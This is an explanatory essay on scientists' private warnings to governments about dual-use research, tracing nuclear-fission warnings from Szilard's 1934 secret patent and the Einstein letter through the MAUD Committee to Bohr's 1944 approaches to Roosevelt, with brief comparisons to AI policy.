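# Private Warnings from Scientists to Governments about Dual-Use Research, from Nuclear Fission to AI

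## What a private warning is and why scientists give one

A private warning is a message about a danger in research that the sender gives to officials and not to the public. Probably the best-known example in the history of science dates from 1939. That summer the physicist Leo Szilard wanted President Franklin Roosevelt to know that uranium might make a bomb, but he knew no one who could pass the message on. His solution was a letter signed by Albert Einstein, which the economist Alexander Sachs took to the White House in October. Scientists have since sent governments private warnings about germ weapons, nuclear testing and, in the past decade, artificial intelligence (AI).

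The research behind these warnings is dual-use, meaning it serves peaceful ends but could also serve weapons or cause mass harm. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) uses a narrower definition that requires deliberate misuse of the results, and it treats laboratory accidents separately, as a matter of biosafety. WHO considers the framework's principles applicable to other sciences too, but its definition leaves out unintended harm, which is a large part of what AI researchers warn about.

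Almost any research could conceivably be used for harm, so officials need a threshold. WHO calls dual-use research "of concern" when people could use its results to do harm with little or no modification. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which in July replaced a policy based on that category, defines research as having dangerous potential if experts in the field would expect a harmful outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". It excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A scientist who writes to a president does not have to apply a standard like these.

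A scientist giving a private warning follows no set procedure. Personal letters, mutual friends and unrecorded briefings are all informal channels, and many of them depend on an intermediary to carry the message to an official the scientist cannot reach. The intermediary may also choose how to deliver it. According to the Nuclear Museum, Sachs insisted on reading the material aloud to Roosevelt because he thought public figures read too much to take in another document.

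A formal channel is a reporting route set by law or policy, which specifies who may report, to whom, about what, and with what protection. The 2026 US policy creates one for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. If the scientist in charge of a project finds that the work may meet that definition, he must stop it at once and, within 24 hours, notify a named contact at his institution, its review committee and the federal agency that funds the work. If he fails to report, he can lose his funding and his eligibility for more for up to five years. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to appoint the contact. The policy itself offers no protection to a junior researcher who reports against a supervisor's wishes.

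### Neighbouring practices

A private warning reaches a few officials, while publication makes a claim available to everyone, including the people best able to refute it and those most likely to misuse it.

When a government commissions advice, it chooses the question and the advisers. The 2026 US policy provides for a review body of this kind to examine risky proposals. The government must name the body's members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies must have a chance to share what they know, and the body reports publicly each year on its recommendations. A scientist who gives an unsolicited warning, by contrast, chooses the question, and usually nobody has checked the scientist for conflicts of interest.

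Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Most scholarship on it concerns wrongdoing. In *Organizational dissidence*, Near and Miceli (1985) modelled the decisions of members who believe they have evidence that their organisation has done wrong. The definition scholars use most often requires illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control. A physicist who reports what he has found in his own laboratory, by contrast, accuses nobody of wrongdoing. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that many existing whistleblower protections centre on violations of the law, but a company that releases an AI model in breach of its own safety policy may break no law. An employee who reports something alarming but lawful may therefore not be making a protected disclosure,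 one for which the law forbids retaliation.

Lobbying for funds is the hardest of the four to distinguish from warning, because describing a danger is a good way to argue for funding. Szilard needed about $35,000 worth of graphite and uranium for his experiments, and the Army and the Navy had both declined to pay. According to *Leo Szilard*, published by the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), the letter that followed was meant to tell Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb and the need to support uranium research at home.

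A single message can belong to several of these categories because each is defined by something different: publication by its audience, commissioned advice by who asked for it, whistleblowing about wrongdoing by what the sender alleges, and lobbying by what the sender wants. For example, an engineer might tell a minister in one conversation that her company has hidden a test result, that its product could bring down a power grid, and that the ministry should fund a safety laboratory she wants to run. Her interest in the laboratory does not make her claim about the grid false, but it gives the minister a reason to check that claim with someone else.

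### The three parts of a warning

*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) argues that warnings combine claims about knowledge, relevance and action in varying proportions. When scientists give the warning, it helps to separate two kinds of knowledge. The technical claim is about what the science makes possible, and the claim about a rival is about what another state or group is doing with it. The request is what the scientists want the government to do, whether to fund, restrict, negotiate or investigate.

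In an invented example, a chemist who develops coatings to quiet hospital pumps finds one that absorbs sound so well that she estimates it would hide a submarine from sonar. She also notices that two specialists in a rival country have stopped publishing on the subject. She writes to her defence minister that the coating would hide a submarine (the technical claim), that the rival navy is already fitting it (the claim about a rival), and that the ministry should fund an urgent programme to coat its own fleet first (the request).

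Her coating may work in a laboratory tank but peel off at depth, while the rival navy, which has not yet discovered this, really is spending money on it. Or the coating may work, and the two specialists may have gone quiet because one retired and the other lost his grant. Even if both claims are true, her request may be unwise, because better sonar might protect the country at a tenth of the price. A request can also be wise when one of the claims is false, since a small sea trial would have been worth the money even for a coating that peels.

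The chemist is an expert on coatings. She knows about the rival navy only what she can infer from a silence in the journals, and she probably knows less about the cost of naval programmes than a junior official in the ministry. But the minister reads all three parts in one letter, and her expertise on coatings tends to make the other two parts seem more authoritative too.

A scientist who found an effect from the open literature has reason to think that competent people elsewhere can find it too. Her discovery is good evidence that a rival could do the work, but much weaker evidence that the rival has decided to do it, funded it and got far. Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her main conclusions, which nobody had separately vetted.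 Szilard was right that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, but the German project turned out to be far behind the American one, for reasons that had little to do with him.

Some warnings lack one of the parts. A scientist who fears an accident in her own country's laboratories makes no claim about a rival, and a cautious sender may describe a danger without recommending a response.

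### Why scientists choose privacy

A public warning has to state what is possible, and that alone may show an enemy where to look. In Grace's account, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and its publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. This risk is the most serious reason for privacy, but it does not apply to everything a warning contains. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on computer security, distinguish the general risks of AI models from specific vulnerabilities. They say developers can make general risks public without much danger, especially where other systems have already shown the same risks, while specific vulnerabilities should be reported first to those able to repair them. By that reasoning, the case for privacy is strong for detailed instructions and much weaker for the news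 that a danger exists. It also weakens as other laboratories reach the same result.

Sometimes no office exists to receive the report, and even where the government has created one, its remit is limited. The 2026 US policy binds institutions that take federal money for the life sciences but only encourages others to adopt equivalent procedures, and its prohibitions exclude most purely computational research. If a biologist at a privately funded firm grows uneasy about a program for designing new organisms, the policy doesn't assign anyone to receive her report, so she has to rely on people she knows.

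It is a crime to publish work from a classified project. The project's scientists may discuss it only with people who have clearance, many of whom run the project or depend on it, so a warning about the project itself has to go above them to a minister or a president.

Employers' confidentiality agreements have a similar effect in commercial research. A contract that forbids disclosure may make no exception for government, even though, as Bommasani and colleagues argue, sharing sensitive commercial information with officials carries little risk if they keep it secure. An employee who talks privately to an official makes it less likely that the employer will find out, but may still be breaking the contract.

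Private warnings also appeal to scientists for less creditable reasons. A scientist whose warning proves mistaken avoids public embarrassment, and meeting a minister gives a kind of standing that publishing a journal article does not.

### What privacy costs

The drawback of a private warning is that nobody outside can correct the claim. In the months before the Einstein letter, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working at Columbia University, concluded from their measurements that uranium in water would sustain a chain reaction. Another physicist, George Placzek, visited and told them they were wrong, because the water absorbed too many neutrons and the uranium would absorb more if they removed some of the water. Szilard gave up the design and began to think about graphite. The correction took one conversation, but it depended on a competent outsider happening to see the work, and a president's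 secretary would not have caught the error.

Bommasani and colleagues make the same case for outside testing of AI models. Independent evaluators vastly outnumber any developer's own team, come from more varied backgrounds, and have no commercial stake in the results. A private warning has none of these advantages. The official who receives it could consult a second scientist, but each consultation spreads the secret further, and the scientists easiest to reach are often friends of the first.

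Officials will find it hard to get help assessing a private warning. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) observes that many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential, and that no international standard exists for weighing the risks of such research against its benefits. So an official may be listening to one of the few people who have thought about the problem, and may have only that person's less informed colleagues to check the answer with and no agreed standard for judging it.

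The claim about a rival is also hard to correct, because intelligence services usually hold the evidence that could refute it and may not be free to show it to the scientist. He may go on repeating in good faith something the government already knows to be false, and the government may let him because it finds his alarm useful.

### Five questions for every case

Anyone judging a private warning afterwards first has to establish what the sender knew at the time, as distinct from what he suspected then or learned later. They then need to trace the warning's route and find out whether an intermediary changed the message. They also need to know who checked the warning, and whether that person was competent to judge the technical claim, the claim about the rival, both or neither. Finally, they need to establish what the government did and what proved true.

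A government's response to a warning is easy to misread. Christoph Meyer and colleagues argue that a warning's effect needs a finer measure than whether prevention succeeded. A government may believe a warning and decide, for defensible reasons, to do nothing. It may also act for its own reasons, which the warning happened to suit, and the scientist is then likely to claim more influence in a memoir than the files support. Hindsight also biases people in the messenger's favour, because they remember the warnings that came true. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* recounts that Meyer wondered whether writers on the subject had this bias, exaggerating the quality of the warnings and underestimating how hard it is for decision-makers to know whom to believe.

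A warning is a false alarm if its technical claim or its claim about a rival turns out to be wrong. The technical claim is usually easier to settle, because somebody can repeat the experiment. A claim about a rival may remain unsettled for decades, until an archive opens or a defector talks. Even then the answer can be ambiguous, because if the government acted on the warning, the rival may have noticed and changed course.

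## Physicists take nuclear fission to governments, 1934 to 1942

### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard first tried to warn a government several years before the Einstein letter, by applying for a patent. He had arrived in England in 1933 as a refugee from Nazi Germany. While thinking about the energy in atomic nuclei, he reasoned that if a neutron (an uncharged particle found in the nucleus) struck an atom and released two neutrons, each could strike another atom, and the reaction would multiply. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium's, so Szilard didn't know which element would sustain such a chain reaction. He still applied for the patent in 1934, because British law allowed an inventor to assign a weapons patent to the Crown, which could then keep it secret.

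On 27 September 1935 Szilard visited the War Office's Research Department at Woolwich and explained his ideas to the Director of Radiological Research. Eleven days later the Director of Artillery, Coombes (1935), wrote to Szilard's representatives to confirm an earlier decision that the War Office had no reason to keep the patent specification secret. Szilard then turned to the Admiralty, which took the patent in 1936 and kept it secret. He had warned the British government that the work might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

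The War Office's refusal was more reasonable than it looks now. Spencer Weart (1976) writes in *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' papers and on interviews, that leading British physicists thought the proposed reaction would not work, and that they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. Some also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. In December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. A few weeks later he heard that German chemists had split uranium, and he sent a telegram to cancel the withdrawal.

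### The attempt to stop publication

Szilard also wanted physicists to keep their results secret. In 1935 he had proposed to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that they share dangerous findings only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British scientists found the idea alien. He revived it in New York in January 1939 and asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to put it to Enrico Fermi. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When he and Rabi asked Fermi why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent, that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard later thought that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking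 precautions.

In early March two groups at Columbia University, one of them Szilard's, detected the neutrons. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued against it. Fermi deferred to the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers. By then Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had already announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Szilard argued that the number released was still worth hiding. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them, and the manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted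 that it would work.

According to Weart's reconstruction, the French declined for several reasons. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. In February Szilard had written to him that a cable about secrecy might follow, but none came for weeks, and Fermi wrote two days after Szilard about competing work without mentioning secrecy. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they strongly doubted that everyone would keep to it. If a rival published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they considered a much nearer prospect than a bomb. They also doubted that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany. An American science news service had wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had announced the same discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. Henry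 Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of 1945, attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, but the French named the news report in their reply.

On 22 April *Nature* published the group's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Weart says this second paper prompted George Thomson to warn the British government and led German physicists to write to theirs. That is doubtful for at least one of the Germans, Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen. He wrote to the Reich education ministry in April, and Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, date the resulting expert meeting to 24 April, two days after the paper appeared. If that date is right, Joos was probably responding to earlier news, and holding back the second paper would not have stopped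 him.

Physicists in America began to keep results secret a year later. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a colleague measured that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could be used in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided in Szilard's favour. That June Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him any paper on uranium that might need to be kept secret before they printed it. He acted without government orders. When Szilard had raised censorship with officials in April, an admiral had suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

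German physicists had meanwhile measured carbon wrongly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, so they relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Kant's *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2002) gives two further reasons for the German choice: an early experiment with frozen carbon dioxide had failed, and Heisenberg had calculated that a carbon reactor would need much more material. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though perhaps without much effect on the outcome.

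### Fermi at the Navy Department

The Columbia physicists had gone to the US government before they went to Einstein. Szilard recalled that his friend Eugene Wigner, another refugee from Hungary, thought the matter too serious for them to handle alone. On 16 March 1939, the day the Columbia groups sent off their papers, Pegram wrote to Admiral Stanford Hooper about the possibility of a uranium weapon. He doubted it would succeed but thought the Navy should not ignore it, and he recommended Fermi as the most competent man in the field. The next day, Fermi spoke for a little over an hour to Navy and Army officers and scientists.

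Szilard believed that nothing came of this meeting. He later heard that Ross Gunn, a Naval Research Laboratory physicist who had attended, had telephoned a colleague to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. The only result Smyth reports is that the Navy expressed interest and asked to hear more.

The archivist Ahern (2003) found a different outcome in the Navy's records. Gunn had been looking for a way to drive submarines without oxygen, and Fermi's talk gave him the evidence he needed to approach his superiors. Three days later he and the laboratory's director requested and received $1,500 for uranium research. Whether or not Ahern is right that historians have neglected the Navy's part in nuclear energy, the grant shows that the warning had an effect neither Fermi nor Szilard could see. When Szilard asked Gunn for money in July, Gunn replied that the Navy had almost no way to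 support such research, although his own laboratory had been doing some for more than three months.

### From Belgium to the White House

In July 1939 Szilard calculated that combining uranium with graphite was a promising way to get a chain reaction. He and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, which had the most important deposits, and they looked for a way to warn the Belgian government. Szilard remembered that Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so he and Wigner drove out to see Einstein at his holiday cabin on Long Island.

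Einstein had not heard of the possibility of a chain reaction, but he saw the implications at once. He preferred to approach a Belgian official he knew rather than write to the Queen. Wigner objected that they shouldn't contact a foreign government without giving the State Department a chance to stop them. They agreed that Einstein would send a letter to Belgium if the department had not replied within two weeks.

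Szilard was uneasy about this plan and consulted Gustav Stolper, an economist he knew from Berlin. Stolper sent him to Alexander Sachs, who told him that the departments were useless and that the matter should go to President Roosevelt. Sachs offered to deliver a letter himself, so the physicists reached Roosevelt through a friend of a friend. Along the way, the warning changed from a request about Belgian ore to a report on a new source of energy and a possible weapon. Szilard was unsure how long a letter the president would read, so he drafted a short version and a long one. Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August.

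Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October, after war had broken out in Europe. By then Szilard, Wigner and Teller were close to looking for another messenger. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), Sachs presented his own summary rather than Einstein's text and covered power generation and medicine before bombs. Roosevelt summed it up as "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up," and Sachs agreed. According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt was noncommittal that day and worried about finding the money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning. Roosevelt wrote to Einstein on 19 October that he had set up a committee.

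### What Einstein signed

Einstein wrote much more cautiously than Roosevelt's summary suggests. In the full text, which appears in the Carnegie Endowment's *Einstein's Nuclear Warning* (2005), he called it "almost certain" that physicists could soon achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium. He thought a bomb was "conceivable", though "much less certain". He wrote that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port but might prove too heavy for an aircraft.

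The first claim was right, although physicists did not achieve a chain reaction until December 1942. The second was right that a bomb was possible but wrong about its form. Physicists in 1939 imagined a bomb made from tons of natural uranium, which Popp and de Klerk state cannot explode in this way. Bohr, Fermi and the French physicists had good reason to doubt that such a bomb would work. None of them had yet seriously considered separating enough of the rare form of uranium to make a much smaller bomb possible.

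Einstein reported two facts about Germany without drawing an explicit conclusion. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German diplomat worked at a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating some of the American work. Both facts correctly suggested that Germany was interested in uranium. Popp and de Klerk confirm that the German official in charge of physics research had obtained an export ban on uranium compounds that year. But an export ban shows only interest, and Einstein had no evidence of how far the German work had progressed.

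Einstein asked Roosevelt only to consider appointing someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep government departments informed, secure uranium ore and speed up experiments with money from private donors. The letter does not ask the United States to begin work on its own atomic weapons, although Lipscombe (2019), in *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb*, writes that Einstein urged it to do so. Szilard recalled wanting the government's blessing so that he could raise money from foundations.

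### Six thousand dollars

The Advisory Committee on Uranium met on 21 October under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one member from the Army and one from the Navy. Szilard, Wigner and Teller attended. Fermi stayed away because of a dispute with the Navy Department, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Money came up almost by accident, when Teller passed on a colleague's opinion that nobody could usefully spend more than $15,000 on the research. The Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much the physicists wanted, and Szilard said $2,000 for graphite and perhaps $6,000 in all. Adamson lectured them on how naive it was to expect a new explosive to make much difference to defence. He said it usually took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and that troops' morale won wars anyway. Wigner politely replied that, if so, perhaps someone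 should cut the Army's budget. Adamson then told them they could have the $2,000.

This is Szilard's version, which he told for comedy. The committee's written response was more serious. Smyth records that its report of 1 November mentioned atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. But the Army and the Navy transferred only $6,000, and Briggs did not report the transfer to the White House until 20 February 1940. At the start of February, Szilard had still heard nothing. He later called it incredible that nobody in the United States had run an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

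### Was the second approach blackmail?

In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper showing how uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction, and asked the editor to delay printing it. He then went back to Einstein and, by his own account, proposed telling the government that he would publish unless it asked him not to and was willing to take some action. Einstein put this more mildly in a letter to Sachs on 7 March, writing that the paper would appear unless someone held it up and raising the question of whether to withhold it. Sachs forwarded the letter to Roosevelt.

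Szilard's biographer William Lanouette called this "a bit of scientific and political blackmail" (quoted in Tillman 2014, *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*). Szilard's recollection supports that description, since offering to keep a secret in return for action uses the secret as leverage. The dates count against Tillman's further claim that the government took the threat to heart and paid, because Briggs had reported the transfer of the $6,000 more than two weeks before Einstein wrote. The threat was also weak, since Szilard had already asked the journal to wait, and Weart counts the paper among the first that physicists deliberately withheld.

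The letter helped bring about a second meeting of the committee in late April, although Pegram had approached the Navy separately and Briggs said he was about to call a meeting anyway. Briggs at first wanted to exclude Szilard and Fermi because the matter was secret. The committee made no definite recommendations. In June, according to Szilard, Briggs dissolved a technical group that included both men, because Congress might later object that the government had spent money on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens. Columbia got its first substantial contract, worth $40,000, that November.

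### Frisch and Peierls

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, took a stronger argument to the British government in the spring of 1940. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is a lighter form, or isotope, called uranium-235. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they argued that about a pound of this isotope, separated from the rest, would make a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite. Such a bomb would be small enough to use, unlike the one Einstein had imagined in a ship's hold.

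Frisch and Peierls wrote one part of the memorandum for readers who were not physicists. They explained that no structure could withstand the explosion, and that the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because the wind would spread radioactive material and kill civilians. But no shelter would protect Britain against a German bomb either, so its best reply would be to threaten to retaliate with its own. Since separating the uranium would take at least several months, they argued that Britain should start at once, even if it never intended to attack with the bomb.

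Einstein's letter had offered two suggestive facts about Germany, but Frisch and Peierls admitted in their memorandum that they had no information about a German bomb. They thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing one, because the theoretical data were all in print, and equally possible that no German had seen the importance of isotope separation. They suggested that intelligence officers look into Germany's uranium mines and purchases, and into the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented what they considered the best method of separating isotopes.

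They were just as open about the main weakness in their physics. Their estimate of a pound rested on unconfirmed theory, and they proposed separating a small sample to settle it. Later published figures for uranium-235 run to tens of kilograms, as much as a hundred times their estimate. Their conclusion still held because it did not depend on the exact amount. Tens of kilograms was far less than the tons physicists had had in mind, and a factory that can separate one kilogram can separate fifty if it is large enough and runs long enough.

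Their practical estimates were less accurate. They wrote that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive" and that a separation plant need not be large enough to attract attention. Popp and de Klerk put the cost of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima at two-thirds of the American project's two billion dollars. A government that believed the memorandum's estimates would have expected a cheap weapon within months and feared that Germany could build one unnoticed.

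Peierls typed the memorandum himself because he and Frisch did not want to trust a secretary with it. Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls* adds that they did not really know whom to give it to. They gave it to their department head, Mark Oliphant, who examined it and passed it to Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser to the government. Britain's existing committee on atomic energy, which had been about to disband, became the MAUD Committee. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* dates the MAUD Committee's first meeting to 10 April 1940.

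George Thomson chaired the committee, and over the next 15 months physicists and chemists at several British universities tested the argument by measuring the properties of uranium, working on separation and estimating the cost of a plant. They reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, although it would need about 25 times as much uranium as the memorandum had estimated. No American official had commissioned a comparable test of Einstein's claims in 1939. Briggs's committee had provided $6,000 for materials and waited for results from Columbia.

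### Which warning moved Washington

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History regards the Einstein letter as undoubtedly vital and writes that it led to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. MIRI disagrees, arguing that Szilard and Einstein's warning to Roosevelt led to the Uranium Committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of work on the bomb.

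The spending supports MIRI's account. By November 1941, more than two years after Sachs's visit, officials had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in all, while the main American radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars. Smyth's chronology also shows the work speeding up after the British results arrived. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, saw a draft of the British report informally in the summer of 1941. Oliphant, who had passed on the memorandum in Birmingham, visited America that summer and discussed the subject with physicists there. Several of them then pressed Bush to move faster.

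On 9 October 1941 Bush briefed Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942) confirms the date and the subject, the state of American and British research on "a possible powerful explosive". According to Smyth, Bush summarised the British views and pointed out the uncertainties, and Roosevelt agreed to expand the work and to pay for it from a special source. An American review committee under the physicist Arthur Compton delivered its final report in November, after Roosevelt had agreed to the expansion. Its members had not seen the British report, so their conclusion was an independent check, though it was more cautious.

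The MAUD report probably did more than Einstein's letter to start the American bomb programme, but the letter did lead to an official uranium committee. A larger research agency absorbed that committee in 1940 and paid for the graphite work at Columbia. Without the letter, Bush might have had less to build on in 1941, though the Navy's interest and Fermi's reputation could have led to something similar.

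### Letters to Berlin and Moscow

While Szilard was worrying about Germany, two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German War Office. On 24 April 1939 they reported that nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive far more powerful than any in use. Like Szilard, they gave their government a reason to hurry. They named no rival, but wrote that the first country to use the explosive would have an "unsurpassable advantage" over the others, in the translation given by the South African Military History Society.

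Harteck told an interviewer in 1967 that he had written because pure science got no support in Germany and the War Office had the money. His technical claim was correct, but the letter's effect is less clear. He did not receive a favourable answer until 22 August. Kant writes that the Army's weapons office had collected information on fission since Harteck's letter and decided to go further after a physicist published an article on nuclear energy that summer. Popp and de Klerk think that the office's head of research had told his staff to follow the subject before Harteck wrote. The office took control of the fission work around the outbreak of war and later seized part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. News of activity at the institute reached Washington by April 1940 and strengthened the case for the American programme.

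In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he searched the journals in a university library in Voronezh for foreign responses to his work. He found none, and noticed that well-known Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one.

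He was right about America and Britain. He had seen a whole field stop publishing, which is much better evidence than one or two specialists doing so. In America, Breit's committee was largely responsible. It had kept the results secret but could not hide the fact that papers had stopped appearing.

Flyorov's letter is unlikely to have been the main reason Stalin's government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. Soviet agents had obtained material from the MAUD Committee in the autumn of 1941, before he wrote, and these secret British papers were better evidence of a foreign programme than a lieutenant's search of a library. His letter may have helped to convince officials that a competent Soviet physicist took the prospect seriously.

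### The truth about Germany

One warning came from inside Germany, from Fritz Houtermans, a physicist at a private Berlin laboratory with ties to the Ministry of Post. In the spring of 1941 he gave a message to Fritz Reiche, a Jewish physicist who was about to emigrate. Reiche memorised it and repeated it in Princeton to the physicist Rudolf Ladenburg, who wrote to Briggs in April. Houtermans warned that many German physicists were working hard on a uranium bomb under Werner Heisenberg, that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work but might not be able to resist his orders, and that the Americans should hurry.

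The message had passed through three people by the time it reached Briggs, and he had no obvious way to check it. Houtermans himself was partly reporting what others had told him, because he had contacts among the physicists on the main project but did not belong to it. Briggs asked for an outside review of the uranium work that spring, but Smyth attributes the request to Briggs's wish for an impartial opinion and does not mention the message.

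He overstated the danger. Popp and de Klerk estimate that the German project had fewer than one hundred workers and cost about two million dollars over the whole war, a thousandth of the American figure. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that Germany would not have a bomb before the war ended. Houtermans's claim that Heisenberg was deliberately delaying remains in dispute. Kant notes that one historian has portrayed Heisenberg as a resistance fighter and another as a liar who did not understand the bomb. Popp and de Klerk go further than Houtermans, arguing that the scientists, and even the Army's weapons office, avoided success so that Nazi leaders would not demand a bomb. They infer this largely from what the physicists left undone, but poor organisation, rivalries between groups and mistakes such as the carbon measurement could explain much of it.

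Einstein came to regret his part. Had he known that the Germans would fail, he told *Newsweek* in 1947, "I would never have lifted a finger." The physics in the letter had proved correct, and Germany did have an official uranium programme when he signed it, but he could not have known in August 1939 how little the programme would achieve. Szilard had changed his mind sooner, and by the spring of 1945 he was trying to reach the president again, this time to question the bomb's use. Einstein also played down his own role, calling himself Szilard's "mailbox". If it was the MAUD report that persuaded Roosevelt to expand the work, the United States might well have built the bomb even without Einstein's signature.

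## Scientists inside the bomb project try to reach leaders, 1944 to 1945

When Szilard tried to reach the president again in the spring of 1945, he was working for the project he wanted to warn about. The US Army had taken over the bomb programme in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Groves divided the work so that most scientists knew only their own part. A scientist with misgivings could pass them up through the officers whose plans he was criticising, or he could approach someone outside the project and risk prosecution under the Espionage Act.

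Byers (2002), in the *CERN Courier*, writes that the fear of a German bomb faded from 1943 as Germany lost ground, and that many of the project's scientists began to fear a nuclear arms race after the war. They were now warning about what their own governments might do. Girlando (2026), in *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre*, recounts that Groves told senior scientists around March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, decided to leave. American intelligence officers tried to build a false case against him as a Soviet spy but eventually let him go. A few of the scientists who stayed tried to change the plans.

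### Bohr's case for telling the Soviet Union

Niels Bohr had better access to leaders than the other scientists on the project. In early 1943 he turned down an invitation to work in Britain because he did not think anyone could build a bomb during the war. That autumn he escaped from occupied Denmark, and in London he learned how far the work had gone. He joined the project as part of the British team and took his worries about the post-war world to Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British side.

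Bohr set out his argument in a memorandum for Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, which he quotes at length in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He argued that the American and British lead would not last, because producing the material for a bomb had proved easier than expected and was getting easier. Once other countries caught up, the bomb would threaten everyone, including the countries that had invented it. Ordinary treaties would not help, because a government could sign one and build bombs in secret. Each country would have to open its industry and military preparations to the others, and none would agree without a guarantee of its own security.

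Bohr wanted leaders to approach the Soviet Union early, while it was still an ally. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he warned that a later offer might look like an attempt at coercion. He thought the governments could begin without revealing any technical secrets, by asking one another what they would do if the possibilities that physicists had discussed openly before the war came true. He argued that no government could find out whether the others were sincere without raising the question.

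### Two meetings

Anderson sympathised, but he and Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, thought it was the wrong time to back Bohr officially. According to Aaserud, in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, they agreed that Bohr could talk to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt, who already knew something about the project. Frankfurter spoke to Roosevelt early in 1944 and told Bohr that the president was impressed and wanted to discuss the matter with Churchill. Bohr flew to London with this message in April.

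Bohr received a letter there from the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza inviting him to work in Moscow. Bohr concluded that the Soviets were interested in atomic energy for practical purposes, and he worked closely with the British Secret Service to write his refusal.

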